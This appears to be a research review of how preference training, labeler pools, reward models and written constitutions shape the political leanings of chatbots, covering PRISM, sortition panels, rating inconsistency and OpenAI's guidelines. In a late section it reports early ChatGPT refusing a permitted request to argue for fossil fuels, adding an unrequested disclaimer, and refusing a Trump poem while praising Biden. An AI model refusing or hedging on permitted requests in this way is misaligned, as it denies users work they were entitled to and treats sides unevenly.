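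*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tests how far such training carries over to new questions by leaving some questions out of its mixtures of Republican and Democratic answers. On these questions, the models' stances still moved towards the party with the larger share of the answers, but less than on the questions they had trained on. Most of the movement came between shares of 30% and 70%. A labeler pool could therefore influence a model's stance on topics the labelers never saw, but increasing a majority beyond 70% would add little.

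On the questions covered in training, models that answered directly overstated the share of the majority opinion, as the mathematics of preference training predicts. Models trained to reason before answering stayed close to the proportions in the data.

The study also tested whether later training can undo a stance. A second round of demonstrations with a roughly even mix brought every model tested back to the middle. DPO on an even mix barely moved the models, and shifting strongly partisan ones required a clear majority of examples from the other party. If this holds for commercial chatbots, labelers who only compare answers will struggle to correct a lean that came from the demonstrations, even if the pool of labelers is balanced.

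Replacing labelers with a model doesn't remove the problem. The researchers had partisan models answer math, general-knowledge and common-sense questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the partisan lean, although the data contained no explicit opinion questions.

Both experiments probably overstate how much a real pool of Democratic or Republican labelers would change a model's opinions. They used each party's most common answer as the view of the whole party, but real labelers from the same party would disagree with one another. They also trained models only on contested questions, which made up a small part of the prompts that OpenAI's labelers saw in 2022.

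Training a model on a group's taste in one area also does not necessarily give it the group's politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions gave political answers that differed greatly from the original model's, but their answers were usually similar to each other and did not clearly lean either way. The same could be true of models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of tone.

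## Reweighting and filtering the people in existing preference data

A company that doubts whether its labelers are representative could recruit new ones, but it is cheaper to keep the existing ratings and change how much each person's ratings count. This works only if the data show who gave each rating, and few public preference datasets do.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) released a preference dataset that links every rating to a detailed profile of the rater. They believed it was the first to do so. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Each participant filled in a survey covering age, gender, education, work, marital status, ethnicity, religion and country, and described their values in their own words. The demographic questions did not ask about party or ideology, so researchers can't use the answers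 to balance a pool of raters politically.

Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant to have two conversations with chatbots about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial in the participant's community or country. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. PRISM contains 68,371 rated answers.

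Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Participants gave lower scores to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower scores to refusals, though these and other features of style explained only 6% of the variation in scores. A company that wants its chatbot to withhold opinions may have to tell labelers to reward answers they would otherwise mark down.

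PRISM includes samples that match the US and British populations on age, ethnicity and gender. To test how much the choice of raters matters, Kirk and colleagues let groups of participants from these samples pick their favorite of 21 models, then checked how well the pick suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited others badly. Groups of 100 American men served the whole population less well than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to serve the population better on average than representative groups did, but they served non-white people worse. A representative pool may therefore do more to protect minorities than to raise average satisfaction. The most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice when it was among the four on offer.

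### Drawing a panel by lottery

The groups in Kirk's study only chose among finished models. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained new models on the ratings of a representative panel. Sortition is selection by lottery, the method organizers of citizens' assemblies use to choose members.

Picking a panel at random from PRISM's participants would reproduce the dataset's skew towards white, educated Westerners. Sana and colleagues therefore set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. For instance, a category that makes up 20% of US adults had to make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. The quotas covered one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right share of women and the right share of older people but too few older women. The largest panel that met the quotas had 145 members,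 drawn from the 1,394 people with usable ratings.

Many panels of 145 people would satisfy the quotas, so an algorithm sets the probability of drawing each one. It maximizes the chance of selection for the person least likely to be chosen, then for the next least likely, and so on.

Sana and colleagues used this lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' ratings. For the "soft panel", they kept all 1,394 raters but weighted each by the probability that the lottery would select them. Both versions also give a person the same influence however many answers they rated. If Lᵢ is the average training loss on person i's comparisons, and πᵢ is that person's probability of selection, training minimizes:

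hard panel: (1/145) × the sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members

soft panel: (1/145) × the sum of πᵢLᵢ over all raters

The soft panel's loss equals the hard panel's average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw.

The researchers used DPO, with β = 0.1, to train Llama base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared these with models trained on all the ratings without weights, models trained on PRISM's representative US sample, and a base model without DPO training.

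To judge the models, they used a "constitution" of 75 principles from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 US adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and every model answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five versions' answers to each question five times, in shuffled order. The scores below are the average number of rival versions, out of four, that each version beat.

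| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| Representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All ratings, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

At 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's model beat the one trained on all the ratings 61.8% of the time, while the soft panel's model beat it only 52.0% of the time.

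### Was it representativeness that helped?

Since the two panel methods have the same objective on average, representativeness alone should help them about equally. But at 8 billion parameters, the hard panel gained 0.53 over the unweighted ratings and the soft panel gained only 0.08, so most of the hard panel's advantage probably comes from something other than representativeness.

One possible explanation is the amount of data. Among the trained versions, those with fewer raters scored higher at every size. Sana and colleagues gave every version the same number of training steps, so training went through the hard panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full dataset only twice. The small datasets changed the models more, so the researchers retrained those versions for fewer steps to equalize the change. The order stayed the same, but training still went through the hard panel's data about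 12 times.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the researchers drew only one panel. Kirk and colleagues had found that the ranking of models varied a lot between random groups of 100 participants. Like Ali's and Zhao's experiments, this one lacks a random control. Such a control would compare several hard panels with several panels of 145 people chosen without quotas.

Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery covers rare combinations of traits better than the US sample. But the soft panel used the same lottery and scored lower than the US sample. Even the soft panel's small gain may not come from representativeness. Weighting also stopped talkative participants from counting more, and the researchers describe no such correction for the unweighted version.

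The standard of judgment favors the method in one way, since both the quotas and the constitution were meant to represent US adults. That is reasonable if the goal is a chatbot for Americans, and it isn't circular, because the people who wrote the constitution were not the ones who rated the answers. The overlap is also limited. The constitution's participants were broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, but of these, the panel had quotas only for age and gender. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from PRISM's US recruitment. The all-American sample lost, although it should have had an advantage if matching Americans were what counted.

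GPT-5.2's role is a bigger concern. It wrote the questions and ranked the answers, which determined what each principle meant in practice, and OpenAI had trained it with the company's own labelers and guidelines. Its five rankings of the same answers mostly agreed, so it was consistent, but the public might have ranked them differently. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and recommend human judges for future work. They also didn't measure the models' political stances, so a higher score doesn't show that a model moved left or right.

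### Ratings without opinions behind them

Choosing a representative panel makes sense only if its members' ratings express opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and later work suggests that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

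People also make up preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. They choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. Ratings of neutral chatbot answers seem especially prone to this. One PRISM participant scored the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant had in mind.

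To measure inconsistency in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to answers to nearly the same prompt, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. But the answers were identical in only 65 of those 136, and people may have good reason to score different answers differently. A robustness check with the same thresholds found 55% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent, so the true rate is unclear.

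The researchers then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, 4 as mistakes (such as a high score for an answer that only repeated the question) and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. In the most extreme case, a participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

This is weak evidence about political opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on small talk as non-attitudes. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, and they classified none of those as non-attitudes.

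Inconsistent scores also don't always spoil the training data. Sana and colleagues compared scores only within a single turn of a conversation, so a participant's harshness or generosity on a particular day cancels out. But they counted even a one-point difference as a preference. If people's scores for the same answer can vary by 15 points or more, some of these small differences are probably noise.

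The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts contained the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

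### Whom a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked what would happen to harm verdicts in PluriHarms if a developer dropped the least consistent labelers. They used another measure of consistency, dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings of privacy prompts are no more alike than their ratings in general.

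This measure can penalize good judgment. Someone who rates a mild question about privacy 10 and a dangerous one 90 will look inconsistent, although they might give the same ratings a month later.

The more consistent half of the labelers rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the average rating by about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the 13.19-point gap between the halves as the effect of filtering.

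The researchers also simulated majority votes by drawing five labelers at a time for each prompt. They report that filtering out inconsistent labelers flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of labelers voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Removing any half of the labelers would probably flip some verdicts, and the simulation did not include a random half for comparison.

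Ghafouri and colleagues don't list the demographics of the people the filter removes. They test whether traits such as race, gender, age, education, income and political views predict inconsistency among 97 of the labelers, and find no strong predictor. They conclude that inconsistency can't be traced to particular demographic groups.

Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than other participants', but the standard error of 0.024 leaves some doubt about this difference. The estimate is about half the standard deviation of individual labelers' ratios, which is roughly 0.09. If it is right and there were as many men as women, dropping the less consistent half of the labelers would remove roughly 60% of the women and 40% of the men. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, the raters' gender affected how toxic the trained models were.

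Filtering out inconsistent labelers would change which opinions the pool represents, even if it removed the same share of every demographic group. Less consistent labelers tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating), so the filter mostly removes people who see less harm. The remaining pool could match the census and still be stricter than the public. Filtering separately within each group would preserve the quotas, but it would not fix this if the more permissive members of every group are also the less consistent ones.

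Keeping inconsistent labelers also causes problems, and quotas can make them worse. The average PRISM rater had about a 10% chance of being selected for Sana's panel. Someone from a scarce category could have a chance close to 100%, and would then count ten times as much as the average rater in the soft panel. If that person rates answers carelessly, the panel can meet its quota for the category without passing its members' opinions on to the model.

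A developer could reduce the conflict by testing consistency directly while collecting the data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing labelers 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. At the lower rate, this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeated items can identify people who answer at random without penalizing those who draw fine distinctions. The repeats would not reveal a bias that all labelers share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could cause such a bias, but they have not yet tested this. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a trained model.

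Detailed guidelines might also make labelers more consistent, but the more closely they follow a company's rules, the less a representative pool of labelers can add.

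## Reward models that lean without political labels: a test of rival causes

A representative panel changes whose opinions count, but the training data still contain opinions. Researchers can test how much of a model's slant depends on those opinions by training it on judgments with no political content. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, then looked at how the models scored political statements.

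### Training on facts

The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, on each of four collections of facts and falsehoods. None of these models had previously been trained on human preferences. FEVER covers people, places and other entities in Wikipedia, and SciQ covers science. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to get false answers from language models. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini wrote the fourth collection, 4,000 very simple true and false statements.

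For the political test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, in a similar style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that clean energy subsidies waste taxpayers' money.

The left-leaning statements got the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four collections. Larger models usually leaned further left, but size wasn't the only difference between them, because the researchers retrained every parameter of the smallest model and used a lighter method for the other two. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary preference data, also leaned left.

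The lean is in the same direction without the political labels, but it's harder to say how much of it remains. In the researchers' regression, the general advantage of left-leaning statements was 0.516 for the ordinary reward models and 0.050 for the truth-trained ones. But different reward models can use very different scales, so these figures don't show that ordinary preference data caused nine tenths of the lean.

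### The lean by topic

The lean on each topic is the general effect plus the regression's effect for that topic. Figures can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Left by 1.37 | Left by 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | Left by 0.86 | Left by 0.11 |
| Labor unions | Left by 0.67 | Left by 0.23 |
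| LGBTQ+ rights | Left by 0.54 | Left by 0.12 |
| Immigration | Left by 0.35 | Left by 0.10 |
| Death penalty | Left by 0.48 | Right by 0.15 |
| Taxation | Right by 0.13 | Right by 0.03 |

The truth-trained reward models lean left more than three times as far on labor unions as on climate change. This is evidence against the idea that they lean left because the left is right about more of the facts. If that were the cause, they should lean furthest on climate change, where the scientific evidence is strong and many right-leaning statements dispute it, rather than on unions, which people mostly argue about on grounds of interest and fairness. It would also be hard to explain why the same models score conservative statements higher on the death penalty.

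Fulay and colleagues checked two other explanations. One was that political content had slipped into the factual data, so they searched for it with keywords and read the matches. Political content made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, including 35 SciQ items about climate change. They removed it before training the models reported here.

The other possible cause was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", a reward model could learn to give such words lower scores and appear to have a political view. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a lean similar to that of the reward models on the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, but not on the other three collections. Style may therefore account for the lean in that one collection,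 the only one written entirely by machines.

A three-word classifier can't detect tone or how an argument is structured. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and because OpenAI had trained it on human feedback, it may have made one side's case more attractive. Fulay and colleagues also don't report training on randomly shuffled true and false labels, which would have shown whether learning about truth contributed to the lean. They leave the source of the lean open but mention that pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, may teach a model how politicized some issues are.

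### The same preference data on different base models

Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model to output scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much the original language model still influences those scores. They tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

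In an earlier study that used this method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative (such as one about the worst thing ever). On the positive versions, the Llama models ranked words about agency ("success", "capability") higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about communion ("friends", "relationships") higher. The pattern reversed on the negative versions, as expected if the models value these things differently. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

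Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference in the language models themselves. The RLHF formula also works backwards, so any two language models imply a reward that would turn one into the other. The researchers scored each word by

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability Gemma gives the word and q the probability Llama gives it. The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever produce from dominating the list. "Freedom" came out on top, and "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with the models' size.

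Finally, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset largely removed it. A company could collect that many, since Anthropic had collected about 162,000 by 2022. But reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method designed to preserve part of the original model.

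Meta and Google had already trained the starting models further after pretraining, so labelers could have contributed to the difference. But labelers are unlikely to have created it, because the researchers found the same difference in versions that had only been pretrained.

These results don't measure political views. Psychologists who study moral values associate care and fairness with liberals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity with conservatives. On the positively worded questions, Llama's reward models favored words about fairness and authority, while Gemma's favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity, so neither family is clearly more liberal. Because the method compares base models with each other, it would also miss a lean that all of them share, which is the kind that most needs explaining.

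Xiao and colleagues worried that the training formula's penalty for moving away from the starting model would carry that model's bias into the chatbot. Christian and colleagues show that the bias can also get in through the reward itself, so a developer who weakened the penalty would close off only one of the two routes.

### Whose opinions reward models favor

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) put 493 questions from OpinionQA to seven open reward models. Each model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they mostly matched the same groups best. The correlation between their rankings of the groups averaged 0.83 for groups defined by party and 0.91 for those defined by income.

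The best match was with people from the South with less formal education. That looks like the opposite of a left-leaning graduate's worldview, yet Fulay and colleagues had found that one of the seven models, UltraRM, leaned left.

The measure probably causes the conflict. Suppose a reward model scores four options 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The formula turns these scores into 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%. Such a near-even split best matches the most divided groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that, on Pew's questions, these include moderates and people on low incomes. In Elle's results, people earning under $30,000 also rank near the top, and people with more extreme ideologies rank near the bottom. Fulay and colleagues avoid this problem by testing a direct choice between two opposing statements, so their test is the better guide to political direction.

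Elle's results count against the simple view that each pool of labelers gives a model its own distinct opinions. The seven models learned from different preference data, and one of them, Starling's reward model, learned from GPT-4's choices instead of people's, yet they agreed more about whom they match than that view predicts. Elle also tried telling the models whom to represent, for instance by adding a short description of a person's sex or age to the question. This had little effect, and most models matched the target groups better without it.

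### Replacing labelers with a document

If a reward model leans politically regardless of what its labels are about, a developer may prefer to write down the behavior it wants and have a model enforce it. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced Anthropic's version of this approach, which trained a chatbot to be harmless using a short list of written principles and no human labels of harm. In the first stage, as Anthropic describes it, the model criticizes and revises its own answers using the principles, then learns from the revisions. In the second, a model judges which answers fit the principles better, and its judgments replace labelers' choices.

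The document thus serves as the labeling guidelines, and the AI judge serves as the labeler. One stated motive was speed, because a developer who changes the objective no longer has to collect new human labels. But the method replaced human feedback only for judgments of harm.

Anthropic has since applied the approach to politics. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), since early 2024 the company has used "character training", in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that come closer to written traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another lists topics, including abortion rights, gun control and immigration, on which Claude should present different perspectives without taking sides. Such a list settles some cases that a rule about "controversial topics" alone would leave to each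 labeler.

Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026 and said that Claude itself uses it to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. Under this constitution, Claude should give balanced information and use neutral terms on political questions, and be factually accurate even on sensitive ones. Businesses that build on Claude can turn off the balance, for example to offer debate practice.

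Anthropic measures a model's even-handedness by giving it pairs of requests from opposing political sides and comparing the quality of its help. In the 2025 test, which used 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

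These scores are weak evidence that the training worked. They include no comparison with a Claude model that skipped character training. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. And a model that writes equally good essays for both parties could still favor one when a user asks a neutral question.

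Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each pair of answers was even-handed. It agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. This consistency is useful, but two models that learned from similar text could also make the same mistakes. They also sometimes applied different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports the largest gap between them on Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

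### Where people still come in

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names Amanda Askell as its primary author and credits Joe Carlsmith with significant parts. Three other named people, several Claude models and others inside and outside the company also contributed. In 2022, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced most of Anthropic's early preference data. A constitution can concentrate influence in even fewer people, but it is public, so critics can read it and object. The document acknowledges that the intention behind it "is not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

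Anthropic still uses labelers. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks. Anthropic doesn't disclose in the card what share of its preference data comes from these workers or whether they judge political answers.

Human opinions also reach an AI judge through its training, from the text it learned to predict and from any labelers who helped train it. AI opinions also reach human labels, since some labelers secretly use chatbots to do their work.

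### What each cause predicts

| Cause | What it predicts | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler pool | Different labelers produce different stances; labels without politics produce no lean | The first holds in experiments with groups of raters; the second fails in the test by Fulay and colleagues |
| Guidelines | The same labelers under new rules produce a new stance | Detailed rules changed hate speech labels, but that study trained no chatbot |
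| Pretraining text | Models from different companies lean the same way, even with neutral labels | Both hold, although some base models look centrist |
| Choice of base model | The same preference data produces different values | Holds for agency and communion; Christian and colleagues did not test politics |
| AI judges | Models move towards the judge's views | Models trained on GPT-4's choices moved towards American opinion, but the studies did not vary the judge |

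Pretraining text best explains why so many models lean in the same direction, but it explains less well when the lean appears. Qwen and Falcon moved about three points to the left after the base stage, and AI21's tuned model moved only half as far as OpenAI's, so something in the later training matters.

The two findings are compatible if base models learn to associate left-leaning claims with factual writing but don't yet favor those claims in their answers. Such claims may appear more often in training text that resembles an encyclopedia or a textbook. A base model imitates every kind of writing, so its answers could average out near the center. Any later training that rewards a careful, factual style would then also make left-leaning opinions more likely. This would explain a lean after training on science questions, and similar leans at companies with different labelers. This explanation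 is a guess, but researchers could test it by training base models on texts with different political mixtures, then giving all of them the same factual labels.

### Why labels can still matter

Labelers' politics can affect a model's opinions. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on Republican answers, the models moved closer to Republican opinion. Fulay and colleagues' experiment with truth-trained models could not test for this effect, because they had taken political labels out of the data.

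Mathematically, preference training can produce both results. Suppose neutral labels leave the left-leaning answer to some question with a reward 0.2 higher than the right-leaning one. At β = 0.1, a chatbot that initially gave both answers equally often would give the left-leaning one 88% of the time after training. Suppose instead that labelers compare the two answers directly, and 60% prefer the right-leaning one. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns this split, which replaces the earlier gap, and the same chatbot would give the left-leaning answer only about 2% of the time.

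With few comparisons, the result would fall somewhere in between. On a question that no labeler saw, the inherited lean could remain unchanged. Few of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinions, so there would have been many such questions.

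## OpenAI's instructions on controversial topics, from 2022 to 2026

A developer can't collect comparisons on every political question, but it can give labelers a general rule and hope that the model applies it to questions no labeler saw. OpenAI published part of its rules on February 16, 2023, with a blog post titled *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* ChatGPT had been out for less than three months, and right-wing commentators were accusing it of liberal bias.

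### The July 2022 guidelines

The guidelines are dated July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but OpenAI updated them in December in light of the launch, according to *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023). One section covers what to do when a user writes about a "culture war" topic. It lists abortion, homosexuality, transgender rights and "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle."

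The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reprinted OpenAI's instructions for controversial topics. Under them, the chatbot should offer to describe some viewpoints of people and movements, and break politically loaded questions into simpler informational ones where possible. It should not affiliate with one side, such as a political party, or judge a group as good or bad.

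Under the guidelines, the chatbot should generally comply when a user asks it to "write an argument for X". For example, if a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the chatbot should provide it "without qualifiers". The exception is inflammatory or dangerous requests, which promote ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery or terrorist attacks. The chatbot shouldn't argue for these in its own voice, but it may describe the arguments of historical people and movements, so it could explain how slaveholders defended slavery.

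That exception leaves a lot to the labeler's view of history. Communism and colonialism both led to massive loss of life, and a labeler who regards abortion as killing could apply the exception to an essay for abortion rights. A labeler worried about deaths from air pollution could have applied it to an essay for fossil fuels too, but the guidelines give that request as an example of one to grant. A separate list of inappropriate content includes "content attempting to influence the political process", which could cover almost any persuasive essay about a law.

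### Three kinds of neutrality

These instructions combine three ideas of what a neutral chatbot does. Suppose a user asks, "Why should 16-year-olds be allowed to vote?"

| Idea of neutrality | Answer | Instruction that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Take no position | Declines to say whether they should | Don't affiliate with one side |
| Describe several positions | Gives the arguments of supporters and opponents | Offer to describe some viewpoints |
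| Argue any side on request | Gives only the case for voting at 16 | Comply with requests to "write an argument for X" |

The wording of a request often determines which idea applies. "Should 16-year-olds vote?" calls for a range of viewpoints, while "Write an argument for voting at 16" calls for an essay. The "why" question falls between them, so labelers trying to follow the guidelines could still prefer different answers.

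Their disagreement could give the chatbot a political slant. Suppose 55% of labelers read the question as a request for an argument and prefer the one-sided answer to the balanced one. If the chatbot started out equally likely to give either answer, the two-answer formula implies that it would then give the one-sided answer 88% of the time at β = 0.1. If more labelers see "Why should we cut immigration?" as a loaded question, and only 45% prefer the one-sided answer, the chatbot would argue for cutting immigration 12% of the time. It would usually argue for one cause and give a balanced answer about the other, even though no labeler had broken a rule.

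OpenAI stated in its post that labelers should not favor any political group, and that any biases that remained were "bugs, not features". But favoritism can be impossible to see in a single answer. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) describes how ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes" on the grounds that it was not programmed to produce partisan content, yet praised Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". The refusal fits the instruction not to take sides, and the praise fits the general policy of doing what users ask. The unequal treatment is visible only when the two answers are compared, and a labeler who judges answers to one prompt at a time never makes that comparison. Anthropic's later test of even-handedness uses paired requests for this reason.

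### What the post said about labelers

OpenAI said in the post that its guidelines outlined only a few categories of input. Some guidance was specific, such as a rule against completing requests for illegal content, and some was broad, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI also met with its labelers every week to answer questions and clarify the guidance. The published document doesn't include what the labelers learned in those meetings. InstructGPT's labelers had similarly received some of their instructions in a chat room.

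OpenAI promised clearer instructions on bias and on controversial figures and themes. It also said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its labelers, because their backgrounds were "an additional source of potential bias". OpenAI thus accepted that labelers' own views might still influence its models despite the guidelines.

OpenAI gave no date for releasing the labelers' demographics. Santurkar and colleagues, who published their study of American opinion soon afterwards, still had to rely on the survey of 19 InstructGPT labelers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's main public explanation of how it now sets its models' behavior, describes which departments contribute to the rules but not who the labelers are. OpenAI may have published the promised demographics elsewhere.

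### Early ChatGPT against its own rules

The guidelines specify the right answer to the fossil fuel request, which makes it a convenient test. On December 23, 2022, Alex Epstein, who wrote a book in favor of fossil fuels, complained on Twitter that ChatGPT now refused to argue for them. A couple of days later, a writer on the blog Chicago Boyz asked ChatGPT exactly the same question and got a decent essay on their benefits. Boucher (2023) tried the request after OpenAI published its guidelines in February 2023. *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide* reports that ChatGPT's answer opened with a disclaimer that taking a position was "not within my programming".

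The refusal Epstein received may not have broken any rule that existed at the time. The guidelines describe the request as something "a user asked for", and OpenAI revised them that December, so it may have added the example because of complaints like his. The disclaimer Boucher received is harder to excuse because the rule against qualifiers was public by then.

A July 2023 review in The American Mind, a conservative magazine, reported that researchers across the political spectrum had found ChatGPT's answers broadly left of center and pro-environmental. These early academic tests measured the overall lean of its answers, whereas the fossil fuel request tests a particular instruction, so a chatbot could pass one and fail the other.

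A gap between the guidelines and the chatbot could arise in several ways:

- Labelers may not have followed the guidelines. The ratings would then show it, and OpenAI could check them against the text.
- The rule may not have generalized. The chatbot would follow it on prompts like those in training and break it on others. A rule can also generalize too far, and Boucher's disclaimer is what one would expect if a rule against taking positions had spread to requests for an argument.
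- The model may already have leaned. It would then resist requests from one side more than matching requests from the other, and the difference should be visible in the model before labelers worked on it.

The Trump and Biden poems suggest a political lean or an uneven application of the rules, but ChatGPT's answers varied so much between attempts that a single pair of poems is weak evidence. Deciding between the explanations would require the ratings and the earlier versions of the model, and only OpenAI has both.

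In 2026, OpenAI gave four reasons why its models still depart from its rules. Training may lag behind changes to the rules, it can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, it can never cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Labelers who ignore their instructions would be an example of the second problem, but OpenAI doesn't mention them specifically.

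### The Model Spec

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a much fuller set of rules that it intended as guidelines for researchers and labelers producing data for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, though it had taken parts from documentation already in use. It was also developing ways for models to learn directly from the text. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI invited public comments for two weeks without stating whether or how it would use them.

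The 2022 guidelines called for "some viewpoints", but the draft calls for the significant ones, particularly those that reliable sources support. The chatbot should present the strongest reasoning for each, explain how much support each has, and give more attention to the better supported views. It should have no personal opinions or agenda to change the user's mind, but should present the facts even if they conflict with the user's beliefs.

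These criteria give labelers much more guidance, but they don't define "support". On climate change, a labeler would probably judge support by what scientists think. On the voting age, support could mean the share of the public that agrees, the share of political scientists who agree, or the number of countries that have lowered it, and each would justify a different split of space between the two sides. Labelers may also disagree about which newspapers and institutes are reliable.

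Under the draft, the chatbot should encourage kindness and oppose hate, so it isn't meant to be neutral on everything. A labeler rating an answer about transgender rights therefore has to decide which statements are hateful and which belong to a legitimate controversy, and where to draw that line is part of what people disagree about.

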